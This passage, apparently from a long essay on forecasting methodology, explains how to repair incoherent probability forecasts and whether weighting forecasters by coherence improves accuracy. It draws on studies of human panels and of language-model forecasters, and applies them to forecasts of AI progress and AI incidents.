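The theorem does not apply here because it covers only the forecasts the analyst entered. If someone later applied the logarithmic score to the repaired 0% forecast for an incident without M, and such an incident happened, the penalty would be infinite.

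One remedy is to require a minimum probability for each combination that the analyst considers realistic. If an incident without M must have at least a 2% chance, the nearest coherent set has I at 23% and "M and I" at 21%. The penalties for the three rows of the table are then 0.0970, 1.2170 and 0.6370, all lower than those for the original forecasts. Any minimum below 4% also lowers all three penalties. At 4%, the repair swaps the panel's two numbers, and the first two penalties are no lower than before. The analyst still has to justify the minimum, which is a judgement about AI that the panel did not supply.

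### Weighting the answers by confidence

The basic method treats every answer as equally reliable. If the panel is more confident about I than about the link with M, the analyst can multiply each squared difference by a weight. If the forecast for I has three times the weight of the forecast for "M and I", it moves one point and the other moves three, so both end up at 21%.

The weights can sometimes come from data. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* considers experts who each report how often an event occurred in some number of independent trials. If each report is weighted by its number of trials, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence with p and q swapped gives the coherent probabilities that make the reports most likely. There are no repeated trials of $10 billion AI incidents, so the weights would have to come from asking experts which answers they are most reluctant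 to change.

With weights, the repaired forecasts are still on the edge, but the guarantee applies only to a score with the same weights. For example, if M and I both happen, the unweighted penalty for forecasts of 21% each is 1.248, which is higher than the 1.218 for the original answers.

### Treating the answers as measurements

Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, compare an incoherent forecaster to a surveyor whose measured angles and distances are inconsistent. Surveyors expect small errors, and they use the laws of geometry to get better estimates than any single measurement provides. The laws of probability can be used in the same way to improve forecasts.

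The first example is one author's estimates of how a co-author would die. The author gave 33% to heart failure, 27% to cancer, 23% to other diseases and 12% to unnatural causes, which adds up to 95%. The same author gave 41% to heart failure and 31% to cancer, assuming a natural death. These answers make heart failure 1.32 times as likely as cancer, but the first set makes it 1.22 times as likely.

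Lindley and colleagues describe two ways to reconcile incoherent answers. In the *internal* approach, an investigator assumes that the person has underlying coherent probabilities, which the questioning distorted, and tries to estimate them. In the *external* approach, the investigator starts with their own coherent probabilities and treats the person's answers as evidence.

The coherent approximation principle is a special case of the Bayesian approach. Predd and colleagues explain that the squared-distance repair is the most likely set of coherent probabilities if random errors of equal size affected every answer. A Bayesian can instead average over all the coherent possibilities, weighting each by how well it explains the answers. This average is usually inside the polytope.

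Suppose each of the panel's answers has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the investigator initially considers all coherent pairs equally plausible. The average is then about 23.1% for I and 20.9% for "M and I", leaving 2.3% for an incident without M. Requiring a 2% minimum gives a similar result, but here the figure follows from an assumption about errors. A standard deviation of 1 point would give 0.4%, and one of 5 points would give 4.4%.

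The size of the errors therefore matters, but it is hard to measure. Land surveyors can repeat a measurement to estimate its error, but Lindley and colleagues note that people asked the same question twice tend to remember their first answer. The errors may also not be independent, since someone who is too worried about AI will probably give answers that are too high throughout.

### Returning the conflict to the expert

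None of these methods uses what the panel knows about AI. An interviewer could tell the panel that its answers imply a negative probability for an incident without automated research, and ask how likely such an incident is. Suppose the panel says 6%. If it keeps its 24% for "M and I", then I has to rise to 30%. If it keeps its 20% for I, then "M and I" falls to 14%, and the conditional forecast drops from 60% to 35%.

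Both corrections are 0.10 away from the original answers, more than three times as far as the automatic repair. An expert who has forgotten a whole category of accidents needs to make a large change, so the closest coherent set will not be the right one. Choosing the closest set is a sensible default when nothing else is known, but its closeness isn't evidence that the expert believes the repaired numbers.

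Asking experts takes time, however, and those under pressure may change whichever number is easiest to change. Once a survey has closed, asking is possible only if the organisers can still reach people, as Karger and colleagues did by email. An analyst who cannot ask may still have the experts' written reasons.

### Working out why two forecasts differ

Yuan and colleagues tested whether a language model could use such reasons to reconcile forecasts. In their first example, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, this change improves both forecasts. But if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it worse.

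This is compatible with the theorem because the total squared error still falls in the second case, from 0.04 to 0.025. But an analyst who knew why the forecaster had said 50% might have seen that this was the number to change.

The method has three steps:

1. For each question, a language model (Claude Opus 4.7) writes related ones, including the question's negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of increasingly general events.
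2. Another model, GPT-5.1, searches the web and forecasts each question separately, giving its reasons.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the forecasts and reasons in the group and revises each probability.

The researchers trained the third model with roughly equal weight on three goals: forecasting known outcomes accurately, keeping related forecasts consistent, and staying close to the original numbers. The questions came from ForecastBench, a regularly updated test based on prediction markets and public data sets. The final test used 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026, after the release of the smaller model. Groups of related questions averaged about seven questions each.

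The revised forecasts had a Brier score of 0.138, compared with 0.152 for the originals. The table shows this improvement alongside the alternatives the researchers tried. Negative numbers in the table are better.

| Method | Brier score | Wrong totals | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 makes the numbers consistent without seeing the reasons | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
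| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Full method without the reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Full method without training for consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten runs of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |

The automatic repair removed every contradiction but improved accuracy only slightly. The theorem did not guarantee even this small improvement, because the Brier scores cover only the original questions, and a repair can make those forecasts less accurate while improving the related ones. GPT-5.1 also produced perfectly consistent forecasts when asked to, but they were less accurate than the ones it started with.

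Reading the reasons made the largest difference to accuracy, and without them the full method was about as accurate as the automatic repair. Consistency seems to have contributed little, since the model was just as accurate without training for it, and nearly as accurate when it read ten attempts at one question instead of a group of related questions. The advantage over averaging ten forecasts was not statistically significant. The experiment shows that forecasts can become more consistent and more accurate together, but it is weak evidence that the consistency caused the accuracy.

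Applying this to expert surveys would require written reasons for each answer. For example, the panel might have reached 20% by counting past industrial accidents, and 60% by imagining how automated research could outpace safety testing. A reader would then see that the 20% estimate leaves out automated research, and would raise it instead of averaging the two figures. Yuan and colleagues' method could not yet do this for the panel's answers as given, because it handles negations, competing outcomes and nested events but not conditional forecasts.

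### Experts who skip questions

The coherent approximation principle also applies to a group. The analyst finds the one coherent set of forecasts that minimises the sum of squared differences from every expert's answers. If the experts are each coherent and all answer the same questions, this set is the mean of their forecasts.

It becomes more useful when people skip questions, because their simple means can be incoherent. Predd and colleagues give an example with three people, each of whom is coherent:

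| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 75% | 20% | |
| Bob | 60% | | 40% |
| Chris | | 0% | 0% |
| **Mean** | 67.5% | 10% | 20% |
| **Nearest coherent set** | 67.5% | 15% | 15% |

The mean forecasts make "P and Q" twice as likely as Q. Each mean is based on two answers, so the repair moves both by the same amount. If eight people had answered about Q and two about "P and Q", the mean for Q would move only a quarter as far as the mean for "P and Q". *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* supports this approach because it lets experts choose the events they feel able to judge.

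But the method favours people who answer more questions. In an example from *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017), exactly one of three outcomes will happen. Amira gives them 30%, 60% and 10%. Benito gives the first two 20% and 60%, but doesn't forecast the third. His answers imply 20% for the third, so a fair compromise seems to be 25%, 60% and 15%. The coherent approximation principle gives 26.25%, 61.25% and 12.5%, which is closer to Amira's view. Dividing each person's total by the number of questions they answered does not solve the problem.

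The post proposes finding every coherent way to complete a person's answers, then measuring the distance to that whole range. This treats Benito as if he had stated his 20%. For Cleo, who says only that the first outcome has a 50% chance, it has the same effect as giving 25% to each of the others. But Cleo may have skipped those questions because she had no such opinion. Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions* that the existing proposals for this situation all have undesirable features.

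Surveys that give everyone the same number of questions largely avoid the bias. It would matter more on a platform like Metaculus, where a few enthusiasts may forecast every AI question while a specialist forecasts only one.

### Repairing large sets one group at a time

Finding the nearest coherent set of forecasts is at least as hard as testing for coherence, so the full calculation is impractical for large panels. Predd and colleagues' faster program uses *alternating projections*. It makes one small group of related forecasts coherent, then the next, and repeats the cycle until the numbers converge.

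Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 40% chance by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 20% by 2040, which is the wrong way round. The program repairs the first two dates, then the last two, and repeats:

| | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| After repairing the first pair | 35% | 35% | 20% |
| After repairing the second pair | 35% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| After another round | 31.3% | 29.4% | 29.4% |
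| Eventually | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Each repair applies the theorem on a small scale, so it never increases the total squared error, whichever outcomes occur. An analyst can therefore stop early without making the forecasts worse overall. In all five of the researchers' data sets, the forecasts settled within ten rounds.

The shortcut has two drawbacks. First, as with the group-by-group test, the final set of forecasts may still be incoherent as a whole. Second, when the rules are inequalities, the program may stop at a set that satisfies them all but is not the nearest to the original forecasts. A variant called Dykstra's algorithm corrects the second problem.

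### Whether to repair before or after pooling

An analyst with several incoherent experts can repair each person's forecasts and then pool them, or pool first and repair the result. Pettigrew investigates when the order matters. In his example, Amira gives a flu pandemic in a certain year a 50% chance of happening and a 10% chance of not happening, while Benito gives 20% and 60%. With equal weight on each person, the final probability of a pandemic is:

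| Repair | Pooling | Repair first | Pool first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | Mean | 50% | 50% |
| Scaling | Mean | 54% | 50% |
| Squared distance | Geometric mean | 50% | 56% |
| Scaling | Geometric mean | 56% | 56% |

Correcting forecasts by squared distance pairs with averaging them by the arithmetic mean, and correcting them by scaling pairs with the geometric mean (here rescaled to total 100%). Pettigrew proves that, within a broad family of distances, these are the only pairs for which it never matters whether the analyst corrects the forecasts before or after averaging them, provided that the analyst measures distance in the direction for which the result holds.

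Pettigrew suggests using this to choose a method. If the two orders give different results and there is no reason to prefer either, nobody can justify a decision that depends on the difference. An opponent could reply that one order is better, for example that repair should come first because pooling incoherent opinions makes no sense. Pettigrew is unconvinced, because repairing the pooled opinion afterwards makes it coherent anyway.

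His results apply to competing outcomes of which exactly one will happen. With other questions, scaling and the geometric mean can give different results depending on whether one repairs or averages first, and he takes this as a reason to prefer squared distance and the mean. But the order can matter even with squared distance and the mean when the rule is an inequality. Suppose one expert gives the panel's 20% for I and 24% for "M and I", and another coherently gives 30% and 10%. Repairing the first expert's forecasts and then averaging gives 26% and 16%. Averaging first gives 25% and 17%, which is already coherent.

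Pooling first keeps the numbers closer to what people said, and for experts who answered the same questions it follows the coherent approximation principle exactly. But it hides the first expert's contradiction, so an analyst who has the individual answers should check them for contradictions before averaging.

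## Whether more coherent forecasters are more accurate

An analyst who checks each expert's answers before averaging them learns which experts contradict themselves most. *Coherence weighting* gives more coherent people more influence on the pooled forecast. This helps only if they tend to be more accurate, which probability theory does not guarantee. Researchers have looked for a link between coherence and accuracy using quiz questions, elections and share prices, first with people and more recently with language models.

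### Turning an incoherence measure into a weight

Let d be the distance from a person's forecasts to the nearest coherent set. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, turned this distance into a weight w:

w = e^(−βd)

The analyst chooses β. If it is zero, everyone has the same weight, and larger values penalise incoherence more heavily.

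Suppose three experts forecast which company will be the first to build some AI system. One gives a probability for company A, another for company B, and the third for either of the two. Only one company can be first, so the probabilities for A and B should add up to the third expert's probability.

| Expert | A | B | A or B | Repaired forecast for A | Distance | Weight if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
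| Farah | 20% | 50% | 70% | 20% | 0 | 1 |
| Greg | 30% | 20% | 80% | 40% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Hana | 80% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 0.35 | 0.03 |

The simple average of the repaired forecasts for A is 40%. With β at 1 the weighted average is 38%, and with β at 10 it is 24%. With β at 100 it is 20%, which is just Farah's forecast.

Other researchers have used different formulas. One compares each person with the least coherent member of the group, who always gets a weight of zero, however small their mistake. It gives Farah, Greg and Hana weights of 1, ½ and 0. Another divides 1 by each person's rank, which gives them weights of 1, ½ and ⅓.

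### From no link to large gains

The first studies, by George Wright and colleagues in the 1980s and 1990s, found no consistent correlation between people's coherence and their accuracy. Collins, Mandel and colleagues argue in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (2023) that these studies had too few participants to detect a correlation. They also point out that the measure of coherence let opposite errors cancel. Someone whose probabilities for competing outcomes added up to 120% on one question and 80% on the next could have looked perfectly coherent.

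Later studies did find correlations between coherence and accuracy, including a study of predictions for the 2011 baseball season. Superforecasters also do better than other forecasters on tests of logical coherence, according to Collins and colleagues.

*Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* reported in 2008 that its method compared well with other ways of combining real forecasts. Collins and colleagues credit it with showing that weighting forecasters by their coherence improves group forecasts about sport and the economy. But repairing the answers can improve accuracy without any weighting. In their earlier work on fast repair methods, Predd and colleagues found that individual judges became more accurate once the program had removed their contradictions, as the theorem about repair predicts. A fair test of weighting therefore has to compare weighted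 and unweighted forecasts after repairing both.

Wang and colleagues tested whether weighting forecasters, as well as repairing their incoherent forecasts, improves accuracy. They used nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election. Adding the weights made the pooled forecasts significantly more accurate than repair alone, and the program took about as long to run.

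Two features of the study make it hard to say how much of the gain came from coherence. The researchers tested two measures of credibility, incoherence and distance from the group's consensus, and the second could improve accuracy on its own. The forecasts also concerned a single election, in which state results tend to move together. Someone who correctly expected a strong Democratic year would have been right about many questions at once, so the half a million estimates provide far fewer than half a million independent tests.

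In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski and colleagues (2013) asked people extra questions related to the one of interest. They used the answers to make each person's forecasts coherent and to weight them, and reported that the two steps together improved on a simple average by up to 30%.

### Two routes from coherence to accuracy

Collins and colleagues reanalysed data from that research to find out why weighting works. In the original experiments, 58 psychology students estimated the probability of statements on 60 topics. For the first moon landing, for example, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was.

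A student who knows who first walked on the moon gives 100% to Armstrong, 0% to Aldrin and 100% to either. These numbers are coherent, even if the student has never thought about the rules of probability, because correct answers cannot contradict each other. A student who is guessing may well give numbers that don't add up, so coherence is a *diagnostic* sign of who knows the answer.

The second dataset came from 2,858 people who had read about an imaginary island with two species of turtle. They were given some statistics, such as how common each species was and how often each carried a certain gene, and had to estimate others, such as the chance that a turtle with the gene belonged to a given species. Bayes' rule gives the exact answers. Here coherence is causally connected to accuracy, because people get the right answer by combining the given numbers correctly.

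Weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4% for the general-knowledge questions and up to 38.0% for the turtles, compared with an unweighted average of repaired answers.

The 21.4% gain probably overstates the benefit of coherence weighting. Collins and colleagues measured absolute error, which rewards exaggeration, and note that heavy weighting tends to favor people who are both coherent and certain. Some of the gain may therefore come from boldness. The best result also came from simulated groups of 100, which the researchers filled by drawing repeatedly from at most 30 students, so the same few coherent students appeared many times. Still, Karvetski and colleagues had used the Brier score, which does not reward exaggeration, and also found gains.

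Forecasting probably involves both routes. Predicting a $10 billion AI incident requires knowledge of how companies use AI, which might make a forecaster more coherent, and some skill in combining probabilities. But forecasters don't already know the outcome, the way some students knew about Armstrong, and they haven't been given the statistics, as people were in the turtle experiment.

### Why related questions work better apart

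In one of the two general-knowledge experiments, students saw the four statements about a topic one after another. In the other, they went through all the remaining topics before returning to the same one. Weighting worked better when the statements were far apart. Even with simulated groups of two, it beat the simple average in at least 82% of trials, compared with at least 59% when the statements were together.

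Collins and colleagues argue that coherence is a better sign of knowledge when related statements are far apart, because people can hardly remember what they answered 60 questions earlier. When the statements appear together, anyone who notices that two numbers should add up to a third can make them do so without knowing anything about the subject. People who stay coherent across widely spaced statements are more often those who know the answer.

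Putting related questions side by side in an AI survey should give planners answers that fit together, but it also hides which respondents know the subject. Karger and colleagues invited experts to correct inconsistent answers in their survey on AI and the economy, so anyone weighting those experts by coherence should use their original answers. The monthly LEAP surveys keep many related questions apart, but a panelist whose answers conflict after six months may have changed their mind.

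### Limited transfer between tasks

Measuring people's coherence once seems to give an analyst little help in weighting their answers to later questions on other topics. Knowledge of one topic, such as who first walked on the moon, is weak evidence of knowledge of others. Collins and colleagues weighted each student's answer on one topic by the student's coherence on the other 59. This produced small and uneven improvements when the statements were far apart, and almost none when they were together.

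Coherence transferred better in the turtle experiment, where understanding Bayes' rule helps with every question. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* reports a similar limit in an experiment that included real forecasts. Weighting by coherence helped more on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones.

Coherence in a person's forecasts of AI milestones is at best weak evidence that their forecasts of AI legislation are accurate. Analysts who weight forecasters differently should base the weights on answers to questions close to the one they care about.

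### Coherent answers from people who know nothing

Four people in the turtle experiment answered 50% to every question. Those answers happened to be coherent, so the formulas gave them high weights, although they were off by about 25 percentage points on average. With β at 100, groups of 100 sometimes did worse than groups of 25, because a larger group was more likely to include one of the four, and then nearly everyone else's answers had almost no effect on the result.

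Many people answer 50% when they have no idea, which produces a spike in the answers that Karvetski and colleagues call the "fifty–fifty blip". Giving 50% to both a statement and its opposite satisfies the rule that the two must sum to 100%. Leaving that rule out of the incoherence measure made the weighted forecasts more accurate. People who are certain of a wrong answer are also coherent, and no formula can distinguish them from real experts.

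Collins and colleagues generally prefer the exponential formula because it allows milder weighting, and they found little benefit from adding people beyond about ten. They also suggest testing a simpler method that averages only the people who made no mistakes. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) reports a similar test, which used only the experts who were coherent on all three questions. Those experts' average forecast had a Brier score of 0.194, better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. However, averaging usually improves on the typical individual, so a comparison with an equally large group chosen at random would be more informative.

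### Checking language models in bulk

Language models now make forecasts too, and they are convenient to study because researchers can ask a model thousands of related questions, each in a separate session with no access to the earlier answers. This resembles the widely spaced questions in the experiments with students.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured incoherence with an *arbitrage metric*, which treats the forecaster as Hanson's automated market maker with b set to $1. A trader who moves the price of an event from q to p earns ln(p/q) dollars if the event happens and ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] dollars if it does not. The metric is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

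Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance and gives its opposite a 60% chance. The trader does best by moving these prices to about 45% and 55%, which earns about one cent whatever happens. If the two forecasts are q and r, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln[√(q(1 − r)) + √((1 − q)r)]

The trader's new prices are those the Kullback–Leibler repair would produce, and the profit is the total divergence between the old and new prices. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of one cent or more as a failed check. The same gap yields a larger profit when the probabilities are extreme. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points less than 100%, but the trader earns almost six cents from them.

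The researchers generated the questions mostly automatically:

1. They took 242 questions from the websites Metaculus and Manifold Markets, and used a language model to write another 1,000 from news articles. All had known outcomes from after the models' training data ended.
2. GPT-4o wrote related questions, such as the opposite of an event or a combination of two events. To avoid absurd combinations, such as SpaceX's value if Sri Lanka grows more rice, a model rated how relevant the events were to each other.
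3. Another request to a model rejected sets of questions that did not have the intended logical relation.
4. Each forecaster answered the questions separately, usually for 500 sets of questions per rule.

The table gives the correlation across forecasters between the arbitrage metric and the Brier score. A high correlation means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The last column gives the result for a forecaster that assigns 50% to every question.

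| Rule | Website questions | News questions | Does 50% every time pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| "A and B" is within the Fréchet bounds | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| An event and its opposite sum to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
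| If A implies B, A is no likelier than B | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| P(A) matches its forecasts with and without B | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| "A or B" is within its bounds | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| **All ten rules together** | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

The 0.92 is high, but it is the highest of 20 figures and comes from a limited selection of forecasters, so a repeat of the study would probably find a lower figure. The pattern in the last column may be more informative. On the news questions, the three highest correlations are for the three rules that a forecaster would break by always answering 50%. Models that move their answers towards 50% when they have little information would pass the other rules without any forecasting skill, like the four people in the turtle experiment.

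Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models are likely to be both more consistent and more accurate, which would create a correlation even if consistency did not improve accuracy. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, slightly lower than the correlations for all ten rules together.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) avoids part of this problem by also comparing answers from the same model. It tested seven newer models on questions where one probability should equal a weighted average of others. Two were coherent to within about two percentage points on average. Within every model, the answers with large contradictions tended to be the inaccurate ones, which differences in general ability between models cannot explain. However, most of the questions had exact answers that a model could calculate, as in the turtle experiment.

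### Making a model consistent does not make it accurate

If incoherence caused inaccuracy, removing it should make forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program called ArbitrageForecaster to test this with GPT-4o-mini. For each question, the program generates related ones, collects the model's forecasts, and replaces the original forecast with the trader's coherent price. It can repeat the process, using its output as the new forecasts.

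The program became more consistent on the rules it used, especially the rule about an event and its opposite, but it did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other rules. Its forecasts could still break even the rules it used. For example, if three wordings of a question get 50%, 60% and 70%, comparing the first two gives 55% and comparing the last two gives 65%, so the forecasts still disagree.

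The effect of forcing consistency also depends on which consistency rule is enforced. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) describes an experiment with 412 statements in 206 pairs. Making a model's answers coherent raised its accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a statement and its opposite, but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs that worded the same statement in two ways. The model was barely better than chance to begin with, so making two answers agree could easily make a right one wrong.

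Training seems to work better, at least when its aim is accuracy. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on forecasting questions from the news, and its accuracy, calibration and consistency all improved. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, training for consistency did not improve accuracy. These results suggest that learning to forecast well makes a model more coherent, but provide little evidence that training for coherence improves accuracy.

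### Betting against fifteen models

The largest recent comparison uses the full linear test instead of separate rules. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave 15 models the previous 60 daily returns of a company's shares and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of all 14 events that combine one, two or three ranges, such as "in the lowest range" or "in either of the middle two". They asked each question in a separate session.

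Andrews and Sarkar then calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. This equals the smallest limit on how far each forecast may move that still allows the forecasts to be made coherent. In one case, a model gave 40% and 38.33% to the middle two ranges but 81.67% to the outcome falling in one or the other. The last number is 3.34 percentage points higher than the sum of the first two, so moving each of the three by 1.11 points removes the gap, and the bettor can guarantee 1.11 cents per dollar.

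The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to almost 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Even so, the models ranked in nearly the same order on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

This is strong evidence of a link on this task, but share returns are unusual because they are so hard to predict that most of the skill lies in estimating how often they fall in each range. The prompt supplied 60 days of data for that, so the task has much in common with the turtle experiment. Some of the models may also have been trained on the outcomes, which date from August to December 2025. A model that had memorized them would be both accurate and coherent.

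### Linked questions make forecasts look worse

Measured incoherence depends heavily on the choice of questions. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two companies separately and then about combinations of their returns, adding the combinations raised the bettor's guaranteed profit by about 0.24 cents per dollar. Part of such a rise is automatic, because extra questions give the bettor more ways to win and can never lower the measure.

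Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets with the same number of questions to isolate the effect of logical links. The linked sets included combinations that added up to an event the model had also forecast, and the other sets did not. The linked sets gave higher profits, by about 0.1 cents for two companies and 0.2 cents for two days.

A panel that answers many linked questions about AI tends to look less coherent than one that answers a few unrelated ones, even if its members are equally careful, so a fair comparison requires giving all forecasters the same questions.

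Most of the irrelevant remarks added to the prompt, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, also made the forecasts less coherent, as did a recent headline about the company. Random variation was not the main cause, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five attempts.

The model's answers, like the students', were much more coherent when related questions were asked together. Asking about all 14 events at once removed nearly all of the incoherence. This makes the answers more useful as a set, but it leaves an analyst little incoherence to use in comparing forecasters.

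### What carries over to long-range AI questions

Researchers can measure coherence immediately, but they have to wait decades to score a forecast for 2050. Andrews and Sarkar, for example, measured the coherence of forecasts for the return on a single day two, five and ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit was between 0.7 and 0.8 cents per dollar, more than three times the figure for the next day, and it was no higher for ten years than for two. Nobody knows yet whether the more coherent of these forecasts will be more accurate.

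Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks built from 900 questions that will have answers by 2028. Those answers will provide a partial test of whether the correlation holds over several years. The website questions in their original study all had answers within a few months.

A more direct test would use people who have repeatedly made forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute has the LEAP panelists' individual answers, and some of LEAP's questions about 2026 have already resolved. The Institute could test whether each panelist's incoherence on the long-range questions predicts their accuracy on the short-range ones. Even a clear result would cover only short-range accuracy, and the general-knowledge experiments give reason to doubt that it would carry over to long-range forecasts.

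Coherence weighting also has a bias that matters for AI in particular, because it favours people who consider every milestone unlikely. If two people both say that a milestone is half as likely by 2060 as by 2040, which is impossible, they make the same mistake in relative terms. But if one gives 40% and then 20%, and the other gives 2% and then 1%, their distances from coherence are 0.14 and 0.007. With β at 10, their weights are 0.24 and 0.93. The arbitrage metric reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it, since the guaranteed profits are 4.9 cents and 0.2 cents.

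An analyst can limit the damage by using a low β and also publishing the unweighted forecast. If the two forecasts differ substantially, readers should want to know whose answers received more weight.

### Errors in a common direction

Weighting and repair both work on contradictions within people's forecasts, so neither can detect a mistake that leaves the forecasts consistent with each other. There is evidence of such a mistake in forecasts about AI. In Todd's October 2026 scoring, superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little progress. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Their six-month predictions typically came true in six to 18 months.

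Todd's own forecasts were higher than most, but still too low. In March 2025, he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

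Forecasts for a single year have sometimes been much closer. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. But forecasters expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and AI reached 72.6%. They were also 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. One unexpected burst of progress can raise many scores at once, so these misses are not independent evidence, but they do show that forecasters can all miss the same burst.

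Coherence checks cannot detect an error that shifts every forecast date by the same amount. If every date in a joint distribution for the arrival years of several milestones is moved three years later, the result is still a joint distribution, with the same order of events and the same gaps between them. If the original forecasts were coherent, the delayed ones are too, so a consistency test cannot show which set is right.

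Averaging more people's forecasts does not reduce an error they all share. Suppose every forecast is 20 points too low for the same reason and also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average squared error is 800 for one person (400 from each source) and 404 for the average of 100 people (400 from the shared error and 4 from the independent errors).

Coherence weighting could even make a shared error worse. In the survey after the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the AI experts' median probability of explosive economic growth was ten percentage points lower by 2100 than by 2070, while the superforecasters' was less than one point lower. If two people had given these answers, a β of 10 would give the superforecaster almost twice the AI expert's weight. In Todd's scoring, however, the AI experts came closer to what happened.
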